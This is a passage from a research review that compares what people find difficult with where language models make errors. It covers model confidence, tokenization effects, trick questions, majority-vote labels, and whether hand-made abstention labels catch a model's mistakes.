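Training the models on people's vote shares made their uncertainty track human disagreement only slightly better. Mickus and colleagues tested this on DynaSent, a dataset in which five people rated each sentence as positive, negative or neutral. The correlation between average entropy and human disagreement rose from 0.12 to 0.20 for the newer models and from 0.13 to 0.14 for the BERT models. Five votes per sentence are a noisy measure of disagreement, which may have hidden some of the improvement.

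### Confidence stated in words

Two studies from 2026 compared the confidence that language models state with human disagreement, and got very different results.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested models on tasks such as detecting irony, hate speech and political ideology. For the politeness task, they had five people's scores for each of 498 items. Across six models, the correlation between a model's confidence and the spread of those scores stayed between -0.14 and 0.14. The only statistically significant correlations were positive, so those models were slightly more confident on items where people's scores differed more.

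In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) studied a much narrower task for Khan Academy, an education non-profit. Three experts read conversations about mathematics between high-school students and a chatbot, and judged whether each student had met a stated criterion. Three small models made the same 2,100 judgements and gave the probability that each was correct.

All three models were less confident on the 213 judgements that split the experts than on the unanimous ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap, at 1.16 standard deviations, with an average confidence of 83% on the split judgements and 91% on the unanimous ones. If confidence were normally distributed in each group, a random split judgement would have lower confidence than a random unanimous one about 79% of the time. The gaps for GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were 0.69 and 0.53 standard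 deviations.

Burleigh also measured how long the experts took, adjusting for each expert's usual speed. The models tended to be less confident on items that experts took longer to judge, with correlations of −0.43 for Haiku, −0.27 for GPT-5.4 nano and −0.18 for Gemini. The weak result for Gemini isn't surprising, because it gave only three different confidence values in 2,100 judgements, and nearly always one close to 100%.

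Differences between the tasks may explain the contrast between the studies. A judge of mathematical understanding has a written criterion to apply, and Burleigh included only criteria on which the experts mostly agreed, whereas judgments of politeness depend more on the reader. Burleigh also warns that the models may not have recognised the ambiguity that divided the experts. A long conversation takes people more time to read and may also lower a model's confidence, so length alone could produce a correlation between the two.

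### Do people and models make the same mistakes?

Some tasks have an answer key that doesn't depend on people's votes, so researchers can compare actual mistakes instead of hesitation.

*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) compares human and model difficulty on the *New York Times* Spelling Bee. Players get seven letters and must find words of at least four letters that use only those letters and include a particular one. The newspaper's platform reports how many of 10,000 solvers found each word, so the human difficulty figures have almost no sampling noise. Solvers could use hints, however, which makes the words look easier than they are. Tuck and Verma gave 58 of these puzzles to seven models, with various limits on how much the models could write or reason.

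The correlation between the words people missed and the words a model missed ranged from 0.28 to 0.42. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest values, at 0.41 and 0.42. Most of the models came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

The models almost always missed some words that most people found. When "data" was a valid answer, 91% of people found it, but the models found it in only 6% of their attempts. For "loll", the figures were 83% and 2%. These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because the models missed most words. Of the 39 set-ups, 30 used Qwen models, and the best of those found only 23% of all the words. Still, if the same words were easy for models and people, the models should have found "data" much more often than the average word.

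Part of the correlation arises because long words are harder for both people and models, though length affects the weaker models far more. People's success rate was 1.3 times as high on four-letter words as on words of seven or more letters, while for models this ratio ranged from 1.5 to more than 71.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, compared how difficult exam questions are for students and for language models. They gave 21 language models questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), a Cambridge test of English reading and the two parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. Each question already had a difficulty rating based on real students' results. To rate its difficulty for the language models, they used a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. Because every language model answered every question,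 this ranks the questions in the same order as counting how many language models got each one wrong.

| Exam | Rank correlation | Questions nearly all models solved | Same, among the hardest third for students | Questions most models missed, among the easiest third for students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
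| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

On the medical exam, the chance that nearly all models (about 90%) solved a question drops only from 76% to 70% once we know that the question was among the hardest for students. Student difficulty made much more of a difference on the other three exams.

Many questions were hard for students and easy for models, but hardly any were easy for students and hard for most models. In SAT mathematics, only 1.3% of the easiest third, about six questions, were hard for most models. These results support only half of Schusters's claim on this kind of material. But the count covers only failures that most of the models shared, so an individual model could have missed many more of the easy questions. The questions are also public, so some models may have seen them in training.

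In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Zhou and co-workers found that tasks people consider easy are generally easier for language models too, but that even the larger models made errors at every level of difficulty, including the lowest. The models they tested are now old, but the result shows that human and model difficulty can be positively correlated even when models make mistakes a person wouldn't expect.

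### Can models predict what people find hard?

Li and colleagues also asked the models to estimate how hard each exam question would be for students. A model, like a good teacher, could correctly predict that students will struggle with a question it can answer easily. Its estimate would then not indicate when it should abstain.

The models saw each question together with its correct answer. Their difficulty estimates had an average correlation of 0.28 with the students' results. GPT-4.1 had the highest correlation, at 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 had 0.34. The estimates fell in a narrow range and were generally too low, so the models overestimated the students. The stronger models also agreed with one another more than with the students.

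Li and colleagues asked each model to act as a weak, average or strong student. No single role helped reliably, but averaging the estimates from all the set-ups raised the mean correlation to 0.35 and GPT-5's to 0.47. However, the models imitated weak students poorly. When they took the exams in that role, their accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point.

The researchers write that the models' mistakes matched student difficulty even less well than their estimates did. That is true for the better estimators, but not for the average model:

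| Exam | Average model's estimates | Models' mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Cambridge reading | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| SAT mathematics | 0.41 | 0.39 |

Li and colleagues then checked whether a model gave higher difficulty estimates to the questions it got wrong. The average AUROC was 0.56, and GPT-5 had the highest, at 0.67. They take this as evidence that models lack introspection. But they had asked the models how hard the questions were for students and had shown them the correct answers, so following the instructions did not require a model to estimate its own chance of being wrong. The result does show that a model's estimate of what is hard for people is a poor substitute for its own confidence.

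### Will stronger models agree with people more?

Across these studies, inputs that are harder for people are usually harder for models too, but the correlation is mostly weak to moderate and depends on the task. With the same models and measurement method, it could be moderate on SNLI and close to zero on MNLI.

Some of the weakness comes from noisy measurement. If both measures contain independent random errors, the observed correlation is roughly

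$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{q_h\,q_m}$$

where $q_h$ and $q_m$ are the reliabilities of the human and model measures, meaning the correlation each would have with a repeat of itself. Suppose that five raters give a reliability of 0.5 and the model's measure has one of 0.9. A true correlation of 0.6 would then appear as 0.4. This can't be the main explanation for the Spelling Bee, where each word had 10,000 solvers, but it may matter a great deal for datasets with three or five raters.

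It isn't clear whether models agree with people more or less as they improve. In the Spelling Bee study, the correlation stayed between 0.28 and 0.30 as the standard Qwen models grew from 4 to 32 billion parameters, although the largest scored 83% higher on the puzzles. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were stronger still, agreed with people more. In Singh and Pakrashi's experiment, agreement on FER+ was 0.47 for the smallest of the three ResNets and 0.42 for the largest. In the study by Mickus and colleagues, the newer language models agreed with people less than the BERT models did on SNLI and more on MNLI, but they also had different training data.

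Rank correlation is a poor tool for answering this question. When a model simply solves or misses each item, and *p* is the share it misses, its correlation with a human ranking can't be higher than

$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

This limit is 0.87 for a model that misses half the items, 0.52 for one that misses 10% and 0.17 for one that misses 1%. A very strong model will therefore have a low correlation even if its few mistakes are all on the items that people find hardest. This may explain part of the low figure on the medical exam, where nearly all the models solved three-quarters of the questions.

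Comparing missed and solved items by AUROC avoids the problem, because AUROC can reach 1 however few mistakes the model makes. To see how AUROC changes as models get stronger, researchers would need to run a series of increasingly strong models several times each on the same items, and give those items to enough people to measure human errors reliably. The items would have to be new, so that no model had memorised them, and hard enough that the strongest model still missed some.

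The Spelling Bee already has much of this, with a new puzzle every day, a fixed answer list and thousands of solvers. But the strongest models that Tuck and Verma tested were small versions of commercial systems, and the strongest in the exam study was GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. If AUROC stayed at about 0.7 for today's best models, human-judged difficulty would still help predict their remaining errors, but if it fell to 0.5, the predictions would be no better than chance.

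## Why an input can be easy for people and hard for a model, or the reverse

Human and model difficulty are imperfectly correlated, so many inputs can be hard for only people or only the model. These differences have several causes, most of which a person can't see by looking at the input.

### Tokens instead of letters and digits

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a language model receives it. Tokens may be whole words, parts of words or short groups of digits, so the model doesn't receive text letter by letter or digit by digit. GPT-5's tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 123456 becomes 123 and 456, and 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The token 456 stands for 456 in the first number and 4,560 in the second.

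In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several commercial models to add 100 pairs of random numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. A person adding on paper has more columns to work through as the numbers get longer, but has no reason to find every third length easier.

Most of GPT-5's errors were misalignments, in which the model adds the numbers as if one had been shifted left or right. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three places and the Gemini models by one. Bie and colleagues attribute this difference to how each tokenizer groups digits. They also cite an experiment by Singh and Strouse in which GPT-4 added more accurately when separators made the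 tokenizer group digits from the right. The case for tokenization as a cause is fairly strong because that experiment changed the tokens but not the sums.

Another common error was to carry a one when a column added up to 9, or to fail to carry when it added up to 10. These errors looked like independent random slips. About 19% of the columns in a random sum come to 9 or 10, so a 50-digit sum has nine or ten of them. If a model gets each of these columns wrong 2% of the time, it will get about 83% of such sums right. A person could mark long sums as risky but couldn't tell which ones the model would get wrong.

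Tokenization is a weaker explanation for the best-known failure of this kind, miscounting the r's in "strawberry". *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that letter counts add up across tokens. If the word is split into "straw" and "berry", a model that has learned that "straw" contains one r and "berry" contains two can answer "three" without receiving the letters separately.

In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested seven models on words of 4 to 10 letters. Whether a model counted a letter correctly had almost no relation to the number of tokens in the word (average correlation −0.05), and was more strongly related to the word's length (−0.21) and the number of times the letter occurred (−0.31). Tokens mattered more when models had to give a letter's position. Models were less accurate at finding the first occurrence of a letter if it was inside a long token (average correlation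 −0.23). So tokenization may interfere more with locating letters than with counting them, at least in models from the time of GPT-4o.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, propose that models can also miscount letters because their last layers suppress the right answer. They studied small open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters that had to give the count immediately. The models did little better than guessing among 1, 2 and 3, and the Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered "1". However, a simple classifier could read the letter count from the models' earlier layers, and a few components in the last layers lowered the probability of the right answer. The suppression is the more important finding, because a classifier can sometimes extract information that a model doesn't use.

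*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) also counts against a general token explanation. When models counted the items in a list, they did better on random strings than on items with about a quarter as many tokens, by 7 to 24 percentage points. (Random strings are also easier to tell apart, which may have helped.)

### Rare tasks and unlikely answers

A task can be hard for a model because the model has seen few examples of it, even if the task takes a person no extra effort. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would do better on common tasks and on answers that are probable pieces of text, because the models are trained to predict the next word of internet text. They expected this even for tasks with a fixed procedure, where probability should be irrelevant.

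One of their tests used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12, although a person with a copy of the alphabet would find them about equally easy. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence had a shift of 12, the model answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is as fluent as the right one, so a reader would have to check the letters to notice the error.

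The probability of the answer also had a large effect. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. In another test, it could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed with 7/5 and 31.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, but part of the pattern persisted in models trained to reason before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1. The model did almost as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones, unless the researchers made the tasks harder. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. o1 also formed acronyms from the second letters of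 words almost perfectly, as it did with first letters, but it needed far more hidden reasoning. The length of the reasoning revealed a difficulty that accuracy didn't show, much as response time can for people.

More recent models still have trouble with some rare material. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models the same 80 programming problems in ordinary languages and in five esoteric ones, which are deliberately awkward to use. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count, and a program in Shakespeare looks like the script of a play. The top models solved every problem in Python. GPT-5.4 had the best result in any esoteric language, 11.2% in Befunge-98, even though it could correct its program several times after seeing how it ran.

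GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had 684,596 projects tagged Python and only 11 tagged Shakespeare. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because no model solved any Whitespace problems even though Whitespace had more projects than Befunge-98 (125 compared with 86). Esoteric languages are also hard for people, and Sharma and Chopra didn't test people, so their experiment shows a gap between familiar and unfamiliar languages, not between people and models.

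Rare words can make some kinds of sentence harder for models but not others. In *FreqBLiMP* (2026), which tests judgements of grammar, seven models' average accuracy on one kind of passive sentence fell from 80.4% with common words to 65.8% with the rarest. Their average accuracy on sentences about causing something to happen barely changed.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) gives a mechanism for why rare tasks are harder for models to learn, and a reason to expect this effect to shrink as models grow. It compared training runs that differed only in how often a particular task appeared. Models learned the more frequent tasks first, and larger models learned the rarer tasks much better than smaller ones did. Models also learned a task less well when its examples arrived in clusters with long gaps between them, even though the total number of examples was the same.

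### Ordinary-looking questions with a catch

Some inputs look ordinary to people but break a pattern that the model relies on. Suppose someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres from home, and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini and DeepSeek models recommended walking because the distance was short.

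The researchers built a set of 1,145 questions with similar traps, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Common knowledge is enough to spot each problem, but the questions also contain numbers that suggest a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of the questions. GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5%, and eight models were below 30%. These figures don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers rewrote and selected questions to make a model fail.

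The models often had the knowledge they needed. Those that had fallen into the trap could often supply the relevant fact when Wu and colleagues asked about it without the original framing. On 44% of the questions, GLM-5.1 recognized the problem and still went along with the request, so a model like this could fail to abstain even after identifying a good reason to do so.

The failures may come from training on text in which most questions about walking or driving do depend on distance. The experiment can't confirm this, because it varied the questions and not the training text. Models can fail in a similar way on images that lack a feature that usually accompanies the right answer, as with the dog in the snow or the chest X-ray without a drain.

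Small changes in wording can also make a question much easier for a model. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a car-wash question, using several prompts 20 times each. The model never got it right when given only the question, but it was right 85% of the time when the prompt told it to set out the situation and the task before choosing an action. The study is small and covers only one question, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

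### Hard for people and easy for models

Differences in knowledge often make an input hard for people but easy for a model. A medical question may be hard for students because few have learned the fact it depends on, while a model that has learned that fact can answer it as easily as any other question. Li and colleagues measured such a gap on a medical exam, where nearly all the models solved most of the questions that real students found hardest. But facts that few people know may also be rare in training text, so obscurity doesn't always give models an advantage.

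Specialist skills can produce the same gap. In Sharma and Chopra's study, experts sorted the 80 programming problems into four levels of difficulty, without regard to programming language, before any model attempted them. The easiest problems require something like adding two numbers, while the hardest need classical algorithms. Someone who can't program would find all of them hard, and a programmer would find the top level much harder than the bottom one. The top models solved every problem in Python, so the ratings didn't help predict their errors. In the esoteric languages, the models solved only problems from the easiest level, so the same ratings were very informative.

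Networks can also use patterns in images that people don't see. The synthetic digits that Pavlovic and colleagues studied came with machine-made labels that often differed from the human majority's choice. LeNet, trained on those labels, reproduced them almost as often on test images where people disagreed (88.0%) as on those where people were unanimous (89.6%). The labels are correct only in the sense that a machine assigned them, so this result doesn't show that the network is better than people at reading digits.

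### How training removes human disagreement

A model may be confident about an image that divides people because its training data contained no sign of the division. Take the face that seven of ten raters called surprised and three called fearful. Developers usually keep only the majority label. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to "surprised", and the other emotions are ignored for simplicity, the training loss with the majority label and with the full vote is

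$$L_{\text{majority}}=-\ln p \qquad\qquad L_{\text{votes}}=-0.7\ln p-0.3\ln(1-p)$$

Training with the majority label pushes the model toward certainty because the loss is lowest when *p* is 1. With the full vote, the loss is lowest when *p* is 0.7, the share of raters who chose the majority label.

Majority voting labels all faces like this one "surprised", which removes the raters' disagreement before training starts. If the developer instead kept the label of one randomly chosen rater for each face, about 30% of these faces would be labeled "fearful". A model that couldn't tell the faces apart would then learn to give "surprised" a probability of about 70%, even with only one label per image.

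Training on majority labels seems to weaken the link between human uncertainty and model confidence without removing it. Pavlovic and colleagues compared LeNet's confidence late in training with the share of annotators who had marked at least one digit as "unsure". On MNIST, the correlation was −0.70 when the network learned from people's votes and −0.47 when it learned from majority labels. On the synthetic digits, the correlations were −0.68 and −0.44, and only −0.09 when the network learned from the machine-made labels. Some of the link may remain under majority labels because an oddly written 4 resembles a 9, so it lies near the boundary between the two whatever its label. These are small networks and simple images, and Mickus and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from vote shares when they trained language models to judge sentiment.

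### Why people disagree

Human disagreement isn't always a reason for a model to abstain. A seven-to-three vote on a face could have any of several causes:

- **Inattention.** Three raters clicked the wrong button, and the model should answer as usual.
- **Unclear instructions.** Some raters named the strongest emotion and others the first one they noticed. The developer should rewrite the instructions and collect the labels again.
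- **Different backgrounds.** Raters from different cultures read the same expression differently. The right answer may then depend on whose judgement the system is meant to reflect.
- **Ambiguity.** The face shows signs of both emotions, so a careful rater with clear instructions could reasonably choose either. If the system must give a single answer, this is the best case for abstaining.

Inattention can produce a lot of apparent disagreement. If each of 51 raters accidentally picked a wrong label 2% of the time, about 64% of images would have at least one dissenting vote, which is also the share Singh and Pakrashi found in CIFAR-10H. The dissent in CIFAR-10H can't all be accidental, since people disagreed more about some classes than others. But when a model is confident about an image with one dissenting vote, that vote may just be a mistake.

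Careful data collection can separate some of these causes. Pavlovic and colleagues included three easy images as attention checks and excluded anyone who failed one. People could also answer "unsure", so a split vote with no "unsure" answers suggests a slip. In an informal look at individual images, the networks had less trouble with apparent slips than with images that had two reasonable readings. Asking the same people again would be a stronger test, because most accidental clicks wouldn't be repeated, while disagreements caused by differences in background probably would.

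### Judging difficulty for someone else

Ratings of difficulty add another source of error, because the rater has to predict how someone else will do. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, call human ratings "highly susceptible to subjective bias", though they don't test this. In their results, several models became less accurate as the rated difficulty of mathematics problems rose. Ratings can therefore be right about broad levels of difficulty but wrong about many individual problems.

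People who know an answer may find it hard to imagine missing it. A labeller who immediately sees that the car has to be at the car wash would probably call the question easy for other people and for a model. Knowing the model's general weaknesses wouldn't always help, since the labeller can't see how the text is split into tokens or how often a task appeared in training.

A task can count as solvable by people even if many people fail it. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the puzzles' designers tested them on over 400 untrained people to make sure that every puzzle was solvable. But *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that only about 75% of individual participants solve each puzzle. A labeller who solves a puzzle could easily overlook the people who fail it.

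The form of the question may matter too. Pavlovic and colleagues cite earlier research in which people showed little general overconfidence on questions with two possible answers, but a lot when they had to give a numerical range. A labeller's estimate of what percentage of people or models will fail may therefore be less reliable than an attempt to answer the question.

### Why the gap moves

Human-judged difficulty is fairly stable, but how hard an input is for the best available model can change within months. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the earlier puzzles with interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that the best score among leading models was 0.50% in March 2026. By September, the best score on its standard harness, the common software that connects models to the environments, was 62.7%. A "hard for models" label would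 have been correct in March but badly out of date for the best model six months later.

*LastWords* (2026) describes a similar change on invented systems for naming numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, made errors on them. Claude Opus 4.8 made practically none, and its few apparent mistakes pointed to a bug in the test.

The gap between human and model difficulty can also change when the same model is given new tools. In Bie and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer mistakes in addition when it could run code. It still failed when it didn't use the code or miscopied the result. Whether long sums are labeled hard would therefore depend on the model's tools as well as the model.

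Progress of this kind doesn't affect labels for ambiguous inputs or for objects outside the task. But labels that mark a model's weaknesses need to include a date and name the model and its tools. Otherwise, an outdated hand-made label can stay in the data until somebody happens to review it.

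## Whether hand-made abstention labels pick out a model's errors

Take an invented example in which a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 of them wrong. People who haven't seen its answers mark the 200 questions that look hardest, and the system declines exactly those. If the model would have got *k* of the marked questions wrong, it makes 200 − *k* errors on the 800 it answers, so its selective risk is

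$$R=\frac{200-k}{800}$$

Suppose a model answers 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and annotators mark 200 of the 1,000 for abstention. Marking at random would catch about 40 errors and leave the risk, meaning the error rate on the unmarked questions, at 20%. If the marked questions include 60 errors, the risk falls to 17.5%, and if they include 120, it falls to 10%.

At *k* = 60 the marks are better than chance, but most of them are still on questions the model gets right:

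| | Model wrong | Model right |
|---|---|---|
| Marked for abstention | 60 | 140 |
| Not marked | 140 | 660 |

Both groups of 140 questions do harm if a developer trains the model on these labels. The unmarked errors have correct answers as their targets, so by the imitation argument they train the model to assert things it doesn't know. The other 140 train it to abstain on questions it can answer.

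Even before any training, the marks may not be worth following. At *k* = 60, the model gets only 30% of the marked questions wrong, so abstaining on them helps only if an abstention is less than 30% as bad as an error.

These values of *k* can be compared with measured correlations between human and model difficulty. If both kinds of difficulty followed bell curves, catching 60 errors would correspond to a correlation of about 0.24, and catching 120 to about 0.75. At a correlation of 0.5, higher than most studies have found, the labels would catch about 87. So hand-made labels would probably do better than chance but miss more than half the errors. In FER+, for instance, marking every face that people disagreed about would have caught 600 faces that most networks got wrong, but it would also have flagged 1,971 others.

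This is only a rough prediction, because people who mark inputs for abstention may be marking questions that nobody could answer rather than difficult ones.

### Answerability and correctness

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. A question about a passage is unanswerable if no person or system could work out the answer from that passage. In selective prediction, a model should also abstain when it would answer wrongly, even if the right answer is obvious to others. A person can judge answerability by reading the question and the passage, but whether an answer will be correct also depends on the model giving it.

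These experiments were the first direct test of whether hand-made abstention labels help identify a model's errors. They used a BERT model trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, to answer questions by selecting words from a passage. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD, and half came from a set the model hadn't trained on, such as questions about news articles. The model got 81% of the SQuAD questions right, but only 18% to 48% of those in the other sets.

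A later version, SQuAD 2.0, adds unanswerable questions that look very similar to answerable ones. Kamath and colleagues trained a second model on this version and compared the two. The table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is roughly the average selective risk in percent over all levels of coverage, so lower is better:

| How the system abstains | Trained on SQuAD | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 |
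|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the model's confidence | 20.54 | 20.81 |
| Threshold on a separate error predictor | 18.47 | 18.38 |

The error predictor is a small classifier trained on 3,200 questions, each labelled by whether the model answered it correctly. Its inputs are the passage length, the answer length, and the model's five highest probabilities. Half of the questions came from SQuAD and half from another dataset, which was never the one used in the test.

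Adding unanswerable questions changed both scores by less than 0.3 points, making one worse and the other better. Labels based on the model's own errors improved the score by about 2 points. That was still far from the best possible score for this model, 9.64, which would require declining every wrong answer before any right one.

Kamath and colleagues also tested the reverse, using low confidence to predict that a SQuAD 2.0 question was unanswerable. The error predictor scored 54.0% and the model's own confidence scored 53.1%, only slightly above the 48.9% from always choosing the more common label.

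The first result shows only that learning to recognize one kind of unanswerable question didn't improve a small model's judgement of its own errors. All the questions in that test were answerable, so training on SQuAD 2.0 could help only by making the model's confidence more informative. Nobody had marked questions as hard.

Labels for scope would have worked better here. A system that answered every SQuAD question and declined everything else would have had 50% coverage and 81% accuracy. At 80% accuracy, the confidence threshold answered 48% of the questions and the error predictor answered 56%. So if a person can identify the sources a model handles badly, declining questions from those sources may work about as well as a confidence threshold. But it also loses the right answers the model would have given to those questions, which for TriviaQA is nearly half of them.

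### Correct, wrong and unanswerable

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) compared SelfAware questions that a model answered correctly, questions it answered wrongly, and unanswerable questions. The study tested five models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Four of them received 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions, and the fifth received 120 of each. The models answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly.

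Wagner recorded two kinds of signal for each question. Output confidence consisted of the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the entropy of the model's prediction for the first one. The hidden state was the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. Wagner then trained simple classifiers to predict correctness and answerability from each signal. The table gives their AUROC:

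| Signal and what it predicts | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence, correctness | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Output confidence, answerability | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Hidden state, correctness | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Hidden state, answerability | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

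Output confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in four of the models, but it was not much better than chance at identifying unanswerable questions. The hidden state separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly. It also predicted correctness well in the three larger models.

The average scores for Gemma show where the wrong answers fall. Both scores are in standard deviations:

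| Score | Correct | Wrong | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability, from the hidden state | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

The model's confidence in its wrong answers is similar to its confidence in its answers to unanswerable questions. But the questions it got wrong have the same "answerable" label in SelfAware as the ones it got right, so a system that followed these labels perfectly would give all of the wrong answers.

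Such a system would still be much better than one that never abstained. Llama 3.1 8B got 42% of the answerable questions right. If it answered every question in Wagner's sample, and every answer to an unanswerable question counted as an error, its selective risk would be 79%. Declining all the unanswerable questions would reduce this to 58%.

Wagner's training labels put correct and wrong answers in the same "answerable" class, which could have forced this result. Wagner therefore retrained the answerability score using only unanswerable questions and questions the model had answered correctly. The wrong answers still scored much closer to the correct ones, at 71% to 85% of the way from the unanswerable average to the correct average.

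This new score did contain some information about errors, ranking a correct answer above a wrong one 60% to 70% of the time. If the scores for correct and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, marking the 200 lowest-scoring questions in the invented example would catch about 57 to 78 of the 200 errors, compared with 40 expected by chance. The selective risk would still be 15% to 18%.

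These estimates come from small samples. The retrained score, for example, was tested on 36 to 54 wrong answers per model. The 0.64 for Qwen2.5 14B in the first row of the large table has a 95% interval from 0.51 to 0.76, so the model's output confidence could be anywhere from nearly useless to quite good.

### How much of answerability is wording?

SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions can largely be told apart by their words. Wagner trained a classifier on only the word counts of each question, and it reached an AUROC of 0.87. Yin and colleagues had picked answerable questions close in meaning to the unanswerable ones, but the wording evidently still differed in many ways. A model could learn most of these labels without learning anything about the limits of its knowledge.

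Wagner repeated the test on CREPE, a set of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions rest on a false assumption. Questions with and without false assumptions come from the same forum, so they differ much less in style, and counting words reached only 0.59 on a sample of 500 of each kind.

The other scores fell too. Output confidence ranged from 0.50 to 0.58 across the five models, and asking a model directly whether the premise was false reached 0.67 at best. Classifiers trained on the hidden state ranged from 0.69 to 0.73, and a simpler method, based on the difference between the average hidden states of the two kinds of question, from 0.74 to 0.78. So the models' hidden states do hold some information about false premises, but the near-perfect figures on SelfAware depended heavily on that benchmark. (CREPE's answers are long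 explanations that Wagner couldn't grade automatically, so this test covers only answerability.)

Classifiers trained on the hidden states for SelfAware's questions, using people's labels, transferred to CREPE to some extent, scoring 0.65 to 0.70. The two sets of questions are very different, so something more general than vocabulary must account for part of that score.

Telling a model to look for false premises isn't enough for it to separate them from sound ones. Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to point out any false assumption instead of answering. It objected to 74% of the false premises, but also to 57% of the sound questions. When Wagner gave this instruction only for questions that the hidden-state classifier flagged, the model objected to 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. If a quarter of questions have false premises, as in CREPE, this raises the share of objections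 that are correct from about 30% to 50%.

Wagner proposes using both signals and answering only when a question seems answerable and confidence is high. In one test, the system could answer no more than 15% of unanswerable questions and no more than half of the questions it would get wrong. Llama 3.1 8B had only 16 correct answers in that part of the data. It kept 12 of them (75%) with thresholds on both signals, 5 (31%) with a confidence threshold alone, and 13 with a single score learned from both signals.

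The proposal is sensible, though the size of the gain is uncertain. People's labels could train the first signal, and the model's own record could train the second.

### Training on labels that ignore the model

Other experiments trained models to abstain using labels set without checking what the model knew. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that takes images and text, on 677 ordinary and 677 unanswerable multiple-choice questions that included "none of the above" as an option. The questions' designers had made the unanswerable ones by removing the right option, substituting options that didn't fit, or swapping in an unrelated image.

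On a separate set of 5,626 ordinary questions, the model had given 4,907 right answers before learning to abstain. Zhang counted how many of these each method lost:

| Method | Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions | Right answers lost | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before abstention training | 54.6% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on the labels | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |
| Answerability classifier, default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |
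| Same classifier, adjusted threshold | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |

The labels clearly helped the model recognize unanswerable questions, but it lost some answers it already had right. To limit these losses (last row), Zhang trained the classifier on the same labels but set its threshold by checking the model's right answers on another set of questions, allowing at most 0.5% of those questions to turn from right to wrong. Setting the threshold based on the model's answers prevented most of the losses, but it also gave up many correct abstentions.

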